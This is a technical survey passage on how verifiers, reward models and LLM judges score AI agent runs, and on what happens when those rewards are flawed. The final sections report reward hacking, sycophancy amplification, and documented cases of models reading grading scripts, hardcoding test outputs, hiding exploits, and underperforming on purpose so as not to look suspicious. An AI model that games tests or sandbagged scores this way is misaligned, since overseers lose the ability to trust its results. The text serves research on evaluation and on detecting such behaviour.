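A similarity metric gives partial credit for resembling a reference answer. For database queries, *Exploring the Landscape of Text-to-SQL with Large Language Models* (2025) describes component matching, which compares the parts of a query with those of the reference. The stricter version, exact matching, requires every part to agree.

Suppose the reference for the school question has four parts: the returned column, the join between tables, the filter for active schools, and the sorting that puts the best school first. A query that omits the filter is wrong but matches the other three parts. Another query finds the highest score among active schools, then looks up the district with that score. It is correct but matches only the column and the join, because its filter has an extra condition and it doesn't sort. Component matching gives the wrong query 0.75 and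 the correct one 0.5, while exact matching gives both 0.

Similarity metrics produce fewer ties than pass/fail rules, but many of the distinctions they add reflect a response's form rather than its success. They give the reference the highest score, so they are safest when nearly all good answers look like it, or when resemblance is the goal, as with the layout score in Sketch2Code. They are a bad fit for agent runs because two successful runs may share hardly any actions.

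### Progress without a strong verifier

Chakraborty and colleagues call an accurate verifier critical, but changing the model that produces the responses can also improve an agent. *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 28 programming problems that Qwen3-8B, a small model, solved in some but fewer than 70% of its attempts.

Their method trains the model separately for each problem. One copy, the proposer, invents related practice problems and writes a program that solves each one. The program's outputs on sample inputs serve as the expected outputs in the tests. Another copy, the solver, attempts the practice problems and earns a reward if its program passes the tests. For a target problem about common divisors of subsets, a practice problem might be to find the largest number that divides at least K entries of a list.

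If the solver succeeds on a share s of its attempts, the proposer earns

1 − 2|s − ½|

The proposer's reward is 1 when the solver succeeds half the time and 0.2 when it succeeds 90% of the time, so the proposer learns to write problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for the solver. Training never uses a verifier for the target problem.

The trained solver then submitted eight programs for the target, and a verifier filtered them. Yoshiyama and colleagues repeated this with seven verifiers. One accepted everything. Three used a few tests chosen to reject about 25%, 50% or 75% of the wrong programs in a calibration sample. Of the other three, one used the problem's public tests (about 3 on average), one used its private tests (about 38), and one used both. A program counted as correct if it passed both sets. The 75% verifier needed only 1.5 tests per problem, although choosing them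 required knowing which sample programs were wrong.

They compared self-play with filtering the untrained model's programs, with voting among programs that behave alike, and with a method that rewrites the prompt after each verdict. All three alternatives got worse as the verifier got weaker. Self-play stayed about level and was best at every verifier strength. With no filtering, self-play raised the share of correct submissions by 35 percentage points.

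The comparison slightly favours self-play when the verifier is strict. If a verifier rejected all eight programs, self-play could keep its score from an earlier stage of training, while methods without such stages scored 0. This cannot explain the 35-point gain, because the verifier that accepts everything never rejects all eight.

On the nine problems that the untrained model solved at most 10% of the time, self-play gained almost nothing. With the strongest verifiers, self-play did slightly worse than filtering, which could still pick out a rare correct program. Voting did slightly better than self-play when correct programs already formed the largest group.

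A model can make progress on a problem it already solves occasionally, even without a good verifier for that problem. It still needs a verifier for the practice problems, and the proposer's program provides a reliable one by defining what counts as correct. This works for programs that a computer can run, but it is less clear how an agent would invent practice versions of a user's vague request. The method also changes the model's weights, so it can't be used on black-box models.

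### The case for and against fixed rules

Running a test usually costs little, and a well-built one returns the same result for the same response every time. People can also read and repair a test, whereas a bias inside a trained model is much harder to locate. Yu and colleagues could find and fix the overly strict tests among their new ones, and their procedure cost about $5 per strengthened task.

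Fixed rules work best when they measure the goal itself. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) gives FunSearch and AlphaEvolve as examples. In both systems, a language model proposes programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. If the goal is a faster program that gives the same outputs, ranking correct programs by measured speed puts them in the right order. Proof assistants, which check every step of a formal proof, come closest to a verifier without false positives, though someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended claim.

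Few tasks come with such a rule. Writing a script for every task takes expert time, and each script covers only the outcomes its author thought of. Repeatability is also a drawback when a test is faulty, because rerunning it gives the same wrong result.

Yu and colleagues suspect that training on test results teaches agents to satisfy the tests instead of the request. Their data fit this explanation, but the 35 incomplete fixes in their sample could equally be ordinary oversights that the tests missed because the developers had not thought of those cases either.

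## Trained reward models and model judges for agent runs

If nobody has written a test for a task, a language model can score the agent's run. It reads the task, the agent's actions and the environment's responses, then outputs a number or a verdict. Some recent verifiers also run their own checks instead of relying only on this record.

### Rewards learned from agent runs

*AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trained a model that can score a run partway through as well as at the end. The three tasks were shopping on a simulated website (WebShop), household chores in a text world (ALFWorld) and simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld).

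An agent explored each task as a tree. From a promising state, it tried up to five next actions, continued each to the end of the run and recorded the final reward. The value of a state is roughly the average final reward of the runs that passed through it. If four runs from a state earned 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, its value would be 0.5. A language model then learned to predict this value from the text of the run so far. Xia and colleagues call the prediction an explicit reward.

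They compared it with an implicit reward, the log-ratio of two policies' probabilities, which they trained on the final rewards of complete runs. As a third method, they prompted an 8-billion-parameter model to choose the best run. Each method picked one of five runs by Llama-3-8B on nine tasks, six of which the reward models had not seen in training. Most of the scores measure how much of the task the agent completed.

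| Method | All nine tasks | Maze | ScienceWorld | Planning games (PDDL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run, no selection | 52.7 | 52.0 | 48.5 | 37.7 |
| Explicit reward | 61.5 | 80.0 | 50.1 | 33.3 |
| Implicit reward | 54.7 | 68.0 | 35.4 | 26.0 |
| Prompted judge | 52.1 | 72.0 | 29.3 | 22.9 |

The prompted judge did slightly worse overall than a single run with no selection, but its choices may still have been better than random ones. In the single run, the agent always took its most probable next token, while the five candidates came from random sampling and may have been worse on average. A fair baseline would be a random pick from the five. The comparison between the three selection methods doesn't have this problem, and the explicit reward clearly did best in it. It is less clear why the implicit reward did worse, since the two reward models also learned from different data.

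Xia and colleagues sampled up to 128 candidate runs on the planning games and compared each scorer's choices with those of an oracle that always picks the best run. As the pool grew, the explicit reward's choices kept improving, but the implicit reward's eventually got worse, as theory predicts when a score is wrong about some of the runs it rates highest. The judge gained little, partly because the longer prompts were cut off at its length limit.

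A trained reward model transfers between tasks better than a trained agent does. Training the agent on ScienceWorld lowered its WebShop score by 43 points, whereas training the reward model on ScienceWorld left the WebShop result unchanged. The reward model also helped an agent it had not learned from, raising the average score of the much larger Llama-3-70B from 62.4 to 74.9.

However, the explicit reward depends mostly on what the agent did, and much less on the result. When Xia and colleagues removed the agent's thoughts and the environment's replies, leaving only the actions, the overall score fell only from 61.5 to 58.3. Adding the environment's last reply, which the standard version leaves out, raised the score only to 62.0. The same actions usually lead to the same result in a simulated world, but they may not on a live website, where a reward based only on the actions can't distinguish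 an order that went through from one that timed out.

### Scores from token probabilities

A prompted judge usually writes a grade, such as 4 out of 5, and many runs get the same one. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, measured this on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents. A judge gave equal grades to a successful and a failed run of the same task 26.7% of the time.

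Their remedy uses the probabilities behind the grade. Before a model writes a grade, it assigns a probability to every grade it could write. Kwok and colleagues take the average,

R(x, y) = Σ p(v) · φ(v)

where p(v) is the probability of grade v and φ(v) is its numerical value. Suppose the judge gives one run a 5 with probability 0.8 and a 4 with probability 0.2, and another run a 5 with probability 0.55 and a 4 with probability 0.45. Both would get a written 5, but the averages are 4.8 and 4.55.

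The full method uses a 20-step scale and asks about three criteria separately: whether the run meets the requirements, whether the output has the expected form, and whether the logs are free of errors. It repeats each judgement eight times and averages all the scores. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, this kind of score produced no ties. It ranked the successful run higher in 74.7% of pairs with one evaluation and 77.5% with sixteen. Combining the three criteria gave 78.3%, compared with 75% to 76% for any single criterion.

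Breaking ties can also create errors. In one task, an agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. In the successful run, the agent compared the new query's output with the original's on the real database. In the failed run, it compared them on a modified copy, and its query failed the hidden test. Kwok and colleagues scored this pair 100 times with each method.

| Score | Successful run higher | Tie | Failed run higher |
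|---|---|---|---|
| Written grade, 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Average grade, 5 steps | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Average grade, 20 steps | 77 | 0 | 23 |

The 20-step average is better for best-of-N, since the written grade, with its 88 ties broken at random, would pick the successful run only 56 times in 100. In a refinement loop that already holds the successful run, the written grade is safer because it would never have replaced that run with the failed one, whereas the 20-step average would have done so 23% of the time. But because it ties so often, the written grade is nearly useless when the loop holds the failed run.

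The general gain from token probabilities is smaller than it looks, because Kwok and colleagues count every tie as a failure. GPT-5.5 does not reveal its token probabilities, so they had it write an analysis, which Gemini 2.5 Flash then read to supply the probabilities. This method ranked 80.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own written grades. But the written grades tied on another 10.9% of pairs, and breaking those ties at random would get half of them right, raising the written grades' score to 80.3%. With sixteen evaluations, the corrected figures are 81.6% for written grades and 81.2% for token probabilities, so token probabilities have no advantage on these pairs in either case.

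The method may help more with robot videos. On pairs of these videos, average grades identified the run that had made more progress 87.4% of the time, compared with 70.8% for written grades from the same model, though ties could explain some of this difference too. The best reward model trained on robot data reached 81.4%.

### From pairs to a choice

Comparing every pair among 20 runs takes 190 comparisons. Kwok and colleagues reduce this with a tournament:

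1. Arrange the runs in a random circle and compare each with its two neighbours. Every run appears once as "A" and once as "B" in the prompt, which offsets a judge's preference for one position.
2. Take the k runs with the best results so far as pivots.
3. Compare every other run with each pivot, and the pivots with each other.
4. Return the run with the highest average result.

With k = 3 this takes at most 74 comparisons. In a test with 20 runs per task, it solved 66.2% of tasks, compared with 67.4% using all comparisons and 52.6% using a single run.

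The main results come from smaller pools of stronger runs. For Terminal-Bench V2, Kwok and colleagues drew five runs per task from GPT-5.5. For SWE-bench Verified, they took one run each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5.

| Benchmark | Average single run | Selected run | Oracle | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
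| SWE-bench Verified | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |

The gain on Terminal-Bench is three tasks. On SWE-bench, always using Claude Opus 4.5 would have solved 76.8%, so the judge improved on the best single model by only 1.4 points. The hidden tests that define success on SWE-bench also accept some faulty patches, so even the oracle's figure counts some failures as successes.

Selection is also harder when fewer runs succeed, so the judge is least reliable on hard tasks, where selection could help most. Suppose the scores of successful and failed runs follow two normal distributions with the same spread, and the judge ranks 78% of pairs correctly. If four of five runs succeeded, it picks a successful one 96% of the time. If only one succeeded, it picks that one 52% of the time.

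### Verifiers that gather evidence

A judge that only reads the record can miss what the agent left behind. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, built a verifier that inspects the files and runs programs. It divides the work among six roles, all played by language models:

- An extractor turns the run into a graph of claims.
- A compiler lists the checks that each claim needs. For the final result, it works from the task description and basic information about the starting files, without seeing the agent's account, so the agent can't lower the bar.
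- A critic looks for cases that would pass the checks and still be wrong, or fail them and still be right.
- An "oracle" proposes a procedure for each check, an executor runs it, and a judge reviews the evidence.

Ordinary code then combines the evidence into one of five verdicts: verified, supported, partial, unverified or refuted. A check that crashes never counts as a pass. The verdict comes with the evidence, so a person can repeat the checks.

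Sun and colleagues tested it on 445 runs that Kwok's team had released, five for each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. All five runs had passed on 50 tasks and all five had failed on 3, so choosing among runs could change the result on only the other 36.

| Selector | All 89 tasks | 36 mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, written grades, GPT-5.6 Luna | 74 | 24 |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, token probabilities, DeepSeek V4 Flash | about 78 | about 28 |
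| Agent-as-a-Verifier, GPT-5.6 Luna | 80 | 30 |
| Oracle | 86 | 36 |

The scoring rule favours the new verifier. It counts a task as solved if any of the runs tied for first place passed, so a verifier that gave every run the same verdict would score 36 out of 36. Five verdicts make ties more likely than a fine-grained score does, so the new verifier's lead of six tasks, or about two over the rival's best setting, may shrink if ties are broken at random.

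Sun and colleagues attribute the lead to the rival's closely spaced scores. Across the 36 mixed tasks, the median gap between the two highest scores was 0.049, and in 14 tasks the gap was below 0.02. They used written grades because GPT-5.6 Luna did not provide token probabilities.

The scores are close partly because of the tournament's formula. It scales grades to between 0 and 1, then converts the difference between two runs' grades into a preference, 1/(1 + e^(−difference)). Even a perfect grade against the worst possible one gives only 0.73, so average preferences must lie between 0.27 and 0.73. The scores that Sun and colleagues plotted run from 0.346 to 0.625, which suggests that they are such averages. A gap of 0.049 would then correspond to roughly three points on the 20-point scale. A small gap is a problem only if repeated judgements vary by as much.

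The new verifier's six misses show where gathering evidence can fail. In two tasks, it verified a failed run because it compared the result with files the agent had produced. In two others, it refuted the only successful run because it read the task too literally. One of these runs had loaded a standard Python module that was not on the task's list of allowed modules. In the last two, the sandbox could not run the decisive check. Giving the verifier a stronger model fixed some mistakes about evidence, but not the circular checks or the literal reading.

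The verifier also rejected a program that the benchmark accepts. The task was to compute the largest eigenvalue of a small matrix and the corresponding eigenvector faster than a standard library. After trying 4,083 inputs, the verifier found a two-by-two matrix, with some entries around 10²³, for which the program's answer did not satisfy the task's equation. The benchmark's correctness tests use only one random matrix of each size. Sun and colleagues call the program's failure reward hacking, though it could just as well be an ordinary rounding bug.

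Sun and colleagues also let an agent use the verifier while it worked, so that it could correct mistakes before finishing. With the verifier, the agent solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks, up from 63, and 45 of 50 tasks in CyberGym, a security benchmark, up from 37. On Terminal-Bench, it solved 16 tasks that the plain agent missed and failed 6 that the plain agent solved. If the verifier made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in twenty. The agent took about ten times as long with the checks, and the plain agent did not get the same extra time.

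### Inspecting a desktop

In early 2026, Cui and colleagues built VAGEN, a verifier for agents that use a mouse and keyboard. It starts with the final screenshot and a short summary of the agent's actions. If these aren't enough to reach a verdict, it looks at earlier screenshots. It runs commands or operates the computer itself only if those aren't enough either.

They tested eight verifiers, all built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, on runs by two agents on 361 desktop tasks from OSWorld. The table shows how often five of the verifiers agreed with human labels.

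| What the verifier uses | Runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Runs by UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Final screenshot | 73.8% | 79.8% |
| Last 15 screenshots | 83.7% | 86.7% |
| Last 15 screenshots, plus the agent's actions and text | 84.7% | 85.3% |
| Separate agent that probes the computer (ProRe) | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| VAGEN | 92.9% | 93.4% |

The figures for UI-TARS, a much weaker agent, have a different baseline. Human labelers marked about 70% of its runs as failures, so a verifier that rejected every run would score about 70%.

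Of the runs that VAGEN accepted, 94.0% of Claude's and 88.5% of UI-TARS's were successful, compared with 100% for an oracle. VAGEN accepted about 11% of Claude's failed runs and 5% of UI-TARS's, as calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy. A stronger agent's failures may look more convincing, as Iyengar found for programs. The verifier may also be lenient towards runs by its own model, and these data can't separate the two explanations.

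VAGEN was also the most useful verifier for selection and training. Choosing among five runs with VAGEN worked as well as choosing among eight with the other verifiers. Training UI-TARS with VAGEN's verdicts raised its success rate from 22.4% to 34.3%, while training with ProRe's raised it to 30.5%. Without its tools for interacting with the computer, VAGEN's agreement with the benchmark's scripts on Claude's runs fell from 83.1% to 78.5%.

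This kind of verifier needs access to the computer in the state the agent left it, and it must not change that state while checking. A user who receives only an agent's report can't use this kind of verifier.

Smaller models can also learn to verify with tools. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentV-RL*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to check mathematical solutions forwards from the problem and backwards from the answer, running Python code where needed. It chose a correct answer from 128 candidates on 79.0% of the problems in MATH-500, compared with 55.4% for a 70-billion-parameter reward model. Most of that difference came from the underlying model's ability to reason before judging, since Qwen3-4B in reasoning mode reached 72.4% without this training. On easier school problems, a reward model that scores each step did better than the new verifier (95.4% against 93.3%).

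### An expert model in place of π*

All the rewards so far estimate whether a run succeeded. Another option is to replace the unavailable π* with a strong model and reward the agent for acting as that model would. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tried this on τ²-bench, where an agent handles customer requests for an airline, a shop and a telephone company.

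At each point in a conversation, the expert model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, proposed three next actions. The agent in training, Qwen3-8B, received a reward of 1 for an action that matched any of them, 0 for any other valid action and −1 for an invalid one. Tool calls had to match exactly, while a language model judged whether two messages meant the same thing.

Of the designs here, this comes closest to the ordering condition. If the expert would choose a valid action with probability q, and its three proposals are independent, the chance that at least one of them matches is

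1 − (1 − q)³

This is also the action's average reward. It is 0.94 for q = 0.6 and 0.66 for q = 0.3, and it strictly increases with q, the expert's probability of taking the action. The average reward therefore meets the stronger form of the condition, with the expert in place of π* and a single action in place of a whole response. Matching messages by meaning also avoids splitting the probability among different wordings.

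With only three proposals, the reward can still rank two actions wrongly. In this example, it does so about 6% of the time, when the proposals include the less probable action but miss the more probable one. It ranks the two correctly 34% of the time and scores them equally otherwise.

The reward also inherits the expert's errors. If the expert usually grants a refund that the airline's rules forbid, the agent earns 1 for granting it too. An action that is better than anything the expert proposes earns 0, the same as a pointless one. Yuan and colleagues' Sudoku experiments used an exact solver, and a correct digit still earned 0 if the solver would have filled a different cell next.

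To reduce the expert's errors, Yuan and colleagues showed it information hidden from the agent, including the evaluation criteria and a reference solution, and trained only on tasks that the expert had solved in all four attempts. The table compares the agent's success rate on other tasks after this training with its rate after training on the final outcome alone.

| Tasks | Before training | Outcome reward | Expert's choices |
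|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, held out | 26.1% | 34.8% | 46.4% |
| Retail, held out | 41.5% | 43.4% | 55.3% |
| Telecom, no training in this domain | 20.2% | 13.5% | 22.5% |

The agent still performed well below its expert. On the training tasks, it succeeded in 54.3% of airline attempts and 67.8% of retail attempts. The comparison also can't show that a reward is the best way to use an expert, because Yuan and colleagues did not test direct imitation of the expert's actions.

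They tested the effect of errors more directly in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, where a search program finds every move on a shortest solution. Training with these exact rewards raised the success rate from 5.2% to 28.4%. The rate reached only 14.6% when they randomly swapped the rewards for good and merely legal moves 20% of the time, and 16.8% when they swapped them 40% of the time. Accurate rewards clearly helped, though the small difference between the two noisy versions is probably chance. Random swaps are a milder test than an expert's repeated mistakes, which don't average out.

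### Consistency, confident text and familiar authors

A reward model can rank solutions well without checking whether they answer the question. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, removed the question from the input of several mathematics reward models, and the scores changed little. When one of these models selected from 16 solutions, average accuracy over four benchmarks was 66.5% with the question in the input and 66.1% without it. The average for a single solution was 64.4%.

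Replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed the scores more than deleting the question did, especially on school mathematics. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models mainly check whether the text is internally consistent. This is plausible, but a worked solution often repeats the important parts of the question, so the model may not need to see the question separately. An agent's run may reveal less about the request. For example, a purchase of size 9 shoes that goes through without errors looks fine unless the judge knows that the customer asked for size 10.

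The agent's own commentary can also mislead a judge. When Cui and colleagues added the agent's actions and text to the screenshots, verdicts improved slightly on Claude's runs but got slightly worse on UI-TARS's. They attribute the drop to false statements in the weaker agent's reasoning, and VAGEN's summaries leave out the agent's plans for this reason. The drop was only 1.4 points, or about five runs, so it is weak evidence by itself.

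Scores can also reflect how long an agent has worked. Kwok and colleagues propose their score as a measure of progress because it rises as a run goes on. However, the rank correlation between the score and the step number was 0.85 in successful runs and 0.77 in failed ones, so a rising score is only weak evidence that a run will succeed.

Judges may also favor text written by their own model, a bias that Sun and colleagues cite from earlier research. If one model wrote all the candidates and the judge adds the same bonus to each, their order stays the same, but the bias can change the order when candidates come from different models. In Kwok and colleagues' SWE-bench experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among patches by three companies' models, including Gemini 3 Flash, so a small preference for Gemini's style could have changed some of those choices.

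Self-judgement can still work well. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, the rival approach got its best result when DeepSeek V4 Flash judged its own runs, although that setting also used token probabilities.

### Testing a ranking without π*

Nobody can compare a verifier's ranking with π* directly, so evaluations need another standard, such as human labels or hidden tests. The choice of standard can change the result a lot. VAGEN agreed with 92.9% of human labels on Claude's runs but with only 83.1% of the verdicts from OSWorld's scripts, mainly because the scripts reject some successful runs. Hidden tests also penalise a verifier that is stricter than they are. For example, the benchmark counts the correct rejection of the faulty eigenvalue program as a mistake.

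A held-out metric scores the selected responses on something the verifier did not use. In Chakraborty and colleagues' web-page experiment, the held-out metrics were text and image similarity. If the verifier's score rises while the held-out metrics fall, the verifier's score is probably rewarding something other than quality. This check is weaker if all the metrics share a flaw, such as a bad reference page.

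Some tests of a verifier need no labels. You can pair a run with the wrong task and see whether its score drops, or swap the positions of two runs and see whether the preferred run changes. A verifier that fails these tests has a clear fault, but passing them doesn't show that its ranking is right.

Labels are most useful on the highest-scoring responses, because best-of-N returns those. Suppose a developer has 64 runs for each of 200 tasks. Labelling all of them would take 12,800 judgements. Labelling only the top-scoring run and one random run per task takes at most 400, and the difference in their success rates estimates how much selection raises the success rate. If 80% of the top-scoring runs succeed, the margin of error on that 80% is about 5.5 points.

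The developer can then label the top-scoring run among the first 4 runs of each task, and among the first 16, as a success or failure. If the top-scoring runs succeed less often in the larger pool, the highest scores are misleading, even if the verifier ranks most pairs correctly. Dorner and colleagues' proof implies that accuracy on small pools can't replace this test.

One can look for violations of the order by labelling the top few runs of each task and counting how often a failed run scores above a successful one. Tasks whose labelled runs all succeeded or all failed add nothing to this count. Ties, which affect refinement and best-of-N differently, need a separate count.

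The ordering condition allows no exceptions, so no sample can establish it. If 300 independent pairs contain no reversal, the true reversal rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. An agent that searches through thousands of runs, or trains against the verifier, may find reversals that a sample of 300 would miss.

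## What happens when the reward favours the wrong responses

A reward that ranks responses in reverse also gives a guarantee. If the loop keeps the same acceptance rule, its best response never improves.

### The proof run backwards

Suppose that whenever R scores y₁ above y₂, π* gives y₁ the lower probability. The loop still accepts a new response only if its reward is higher. Each response it accepts is then less probable under π* than the one it replaces, and a rejected response changes nothing. The bracket π*(ŷₜ₊₁|x) − π*(ŷₜ|x) from the no-decline proof can therefore never be positive, and subtracting it gives

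d(ŷₜ₊₁, y*) ≥ d(ŷₜ, y*)

The argument also holds if the chance of success replaces π*. It requires the reward to reverse the order only on the pairs that the loop compares.

In the earlier example, π* gave A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.10, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.20. A reversed reward would score them 3, 4, 1 and 2. The loop starts with A, moves to B and stays there, so it ends with the worst of the four. Best-of-N also returns the worst response it draws. Suppose 90% of responses are right and the reward scores every wrong one above every right one. Best-of-10 then returns a right response only when all ten are right, which happens 35% of the time, compared with 90% for a single draw.

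Complete reversal is easy to fix once someone notices it, because one can use −R instead. A reward that ranks most responses correctly but reverses the order of the highest-scoring ones is harder to deal with. Suppose a loop accepts responses of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, with scores of 1, 2 and 3, and then one of quality 0.1 with a score of 4. The no-decline proof applies to the first two replacements and the reversed proof applies to the last. Because the score rises every time, one cannot tell from the scores where the decline began.

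### Random and systematic error

Suppose a judge's score is the true quality plus random noise, drawn independently from the same distribution each time. Averaging M scores of the same response divides the standard deviation of the noise by √M. Even with one score per response, best-of-N does at least as well on average as a random pick. Any two candidates are equally likely to have their noise values swapped, so the better candidate gets the top score at least as often as the worse one. Such noise therefore reduces the benefit of selection without making it favour worse responses.

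Systematic error does, because the judge overrates the same kind of response every time. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out by how much. They study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but their formulas apply to any flaw. Let g be 1 for a response with the flaw and 0 for one without it. Let U be the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than the response in question. Best-of-N then changes the probability of the flaw by

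N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where the covariance is over responses from the reference policy. As before, only the highest-scoring responses matter when N is large, so the result depends on how common the flaw is among those.

Suppose 10% of all responses have the flaw, but 30% of those in the top tenth by score do. If the flaw is evenly spread within the top tenth and within the rest, best-of-10 returns a flawed response 22% of the time and best-of-50 does so 30% of the time. If the flaw were equally common at every score, the rate would stay at 10% regardless of the number of responses drawn.

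Shapira and colleagues trace sycophancy in models to the people who compare responses for training. If these people prefer answers that agree with the user, a reward model learns to score those answers higher. Hiring more people with the same preference would make the reward model more consistent without removing the bias. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward. The penalty gives the policy closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary training aims for, among all policies that are no more sycophantic than the original model. This method requires someone to have identified the flaw and to have a way of detecting it.

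### A judge that shares the author's mistakes

When one model both writes and judges, both roles are likely to share systematic errors. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested this on 23 college application essays. One copy of a model edited each essay over five rounds, while another copy scored each version from 1 to 10 and wrote feedback. Three people then rated each version with the same rubric, and nobody rated two versions from the same series of edits.

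When GPT-3.5 both edited and judged the essays, it scored the edited versions much higher than people did, and the human ratings fell in the last round. Scores from a separate GPT-3.5 judge that saw only one essay at a time stayed close to the human ratings, so the inflation came from the editing process and not just from using a model as a judge.

Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds each copy could see. When both copies saw the same history, the judge's scores diverged from the human ones, and more so with three rounds than with one. When one copy saw one round and the other saw three, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both copies to misread the rubric in the same way.

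This suggests giving the judge each response without the history behind it. But the separate judge's scores did not guide the editing, and that judge might have become less accurate if they had.

Stopping early would also have helped. The human ratings kept rising with the judge's for grammar and punctuation, but for depth, detail and style they levelled off after one round or fell in the last few. The loop always continued from the latest essay, even though the judge's scores had levelled off by the end. Accepting a new essay only if it scored higher might therefore have prevented some of the final decline, but it would not have helped in rounds where the judge's score rose and the quality did not.

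The problem was milder with GPT-4. Its judge also gave inflated scores, but the human ratings rose in the later rounds. The experiment shows that reward hacking can happen without training. Because it was small and used old models, it doesn't show how common reward hacking is in current agents.

Agents that optimise code have shown the same pattern more recently. In an earlier study printed in the appendix of *SpecBench* (2026), Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues compared the proxy metric that guided an agent with a more realistic evaluation of its code. On KernelBench, where agents speed up code for graphics processors, 73.8% of the optimisations improved the metric without improving real performance. On ALE-Bench, a set of algorithmic problems, the share was 46.8%. These figures do not separate useless changes from harmful ones.

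One remedy in that study is to make the agent criticise its own work, at random moments or whenever the metric jumps. A sudden jump is a sensible trigger because an exploit can raise a score much faster than honest work. But the critic is the same model that wrote the code, so it may miss the same problems.

### Weighing the reward against the model

Another way to limit the damage is to keep relying partly on the reference policy. The rule that Wang and colleagues studied samples responses in proportion to

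π_ref(y|x)^α · exp(w · r(x, y))

where w is the weight on the reward, written earlier as 1/β. They fit α and w on a small set of tasks with known answers, and allow w to be negative.

An experiment tested this on multiple-choice science questions with pictures, pairing LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small model that reads both text and images, with an artificial reward whose accuracy could be set. The model alone was right 63.4% of the time when it sampled its answers and 66.1% when it always gave the most probable one. Choosing answers by the reward alone gives the reward's own accuracy, so a reward that is right 30% of the time gives 30% correct answers.

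When the weights were fitted on 200 questions and restricted to w ≥ 0, accuracy fell back towards the model's own level as the reward got worse. Without that restriction, w became negative when the reward was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate of random guessing on these questions. Accuracy then rose again, because a reward that usually picks a wrong answer helps rule answers out. Fitting a negative w is the practical version of using −R. A single weight cannot fix a reward that ranks ordinary responses correctly but ranks the top ones in reverse, because the weight would have to be positive for some responses and negative for others.

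The same method can combine several scores. Wang and colleagues scored answers to school mathematics problems by the probability that each of four small models assigned to them, corrected for length. The table gives the accuracy averaged over pools of 20 to 200 answers.

| Model that wrote the answers | One answer | Strongest best-of-N baseline | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
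| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 55.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 56.0% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 71.6% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% | 84.3% |

Weighting the scores equally never beat the strongest baseline, so adding more scores is not automatically safer. For answers by the two weakest models, most of the fitted weight went to Phi-3.5, the strongest of the four. Anyone who can run Phi-3.5 would do better to have it write the answer, since its single attempt beats every other row of the table.

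Combining scores also helps much less when they share errors. For a choice between two answers, suppose each of m scorers gives evidence for the right one with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, and that any two scorers' evidence has correlation η. If the evidence is normally distributed, the best combination is right with probability

Φ(√(m / (σ²(1 + η(m − 1)))))

With σ = 2, one scorer is right 69% of the time. Ten independent scorers together are right 94% of the time. Ten scorers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are right only 75% of the time together, and adding more would never raise this above 76%. Ten prompts to the same model are probably closer to the correlated case.

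### Training against a flawed grader

Best-of-N can only pick exploits that the model already produces. Training also reinforces an exploit each time it earns a reward, so one that the model first produces by chance can become common.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested this in four environments with built-in loopholes. One had a flawed metric, one let the model tamper with its reward, one let it evaluate itself, and one involved compliance that depended on context. Models often learned to use the loopholes without being told to.

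Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to question other models and uncover bad behaviour. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, and then used a pass/fail reward on models with a planted hidden behaviour. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established.

Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and included models with nothing to find, on which an auditor that always raises the alarm does badly. When these harmless cases made up half of each training batch, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached an audit quality of 72.7, against 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. Haiku's score for avoiding false alarms stayed at 99.6. Comparisons made the reward harder to exploit, but the harmless cases were still needed to keep false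 alarms rare.

Developers and evaluators have reported similar behaviour in frontier models. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists hardcoding the expected outputs of tests, training on the test set and playing down problems as routine examples. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, collect several documented cases:

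- Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct labels for a task. It then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".
- METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. The model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent set-up.
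- Some intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 looked for and read the grading script. In tests designed to bring out such behaviour, they did so in up to a third of runs.

METR also found in August 2026 that agents had broken the rules of a cybersecurity evaluation. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how they were scored.

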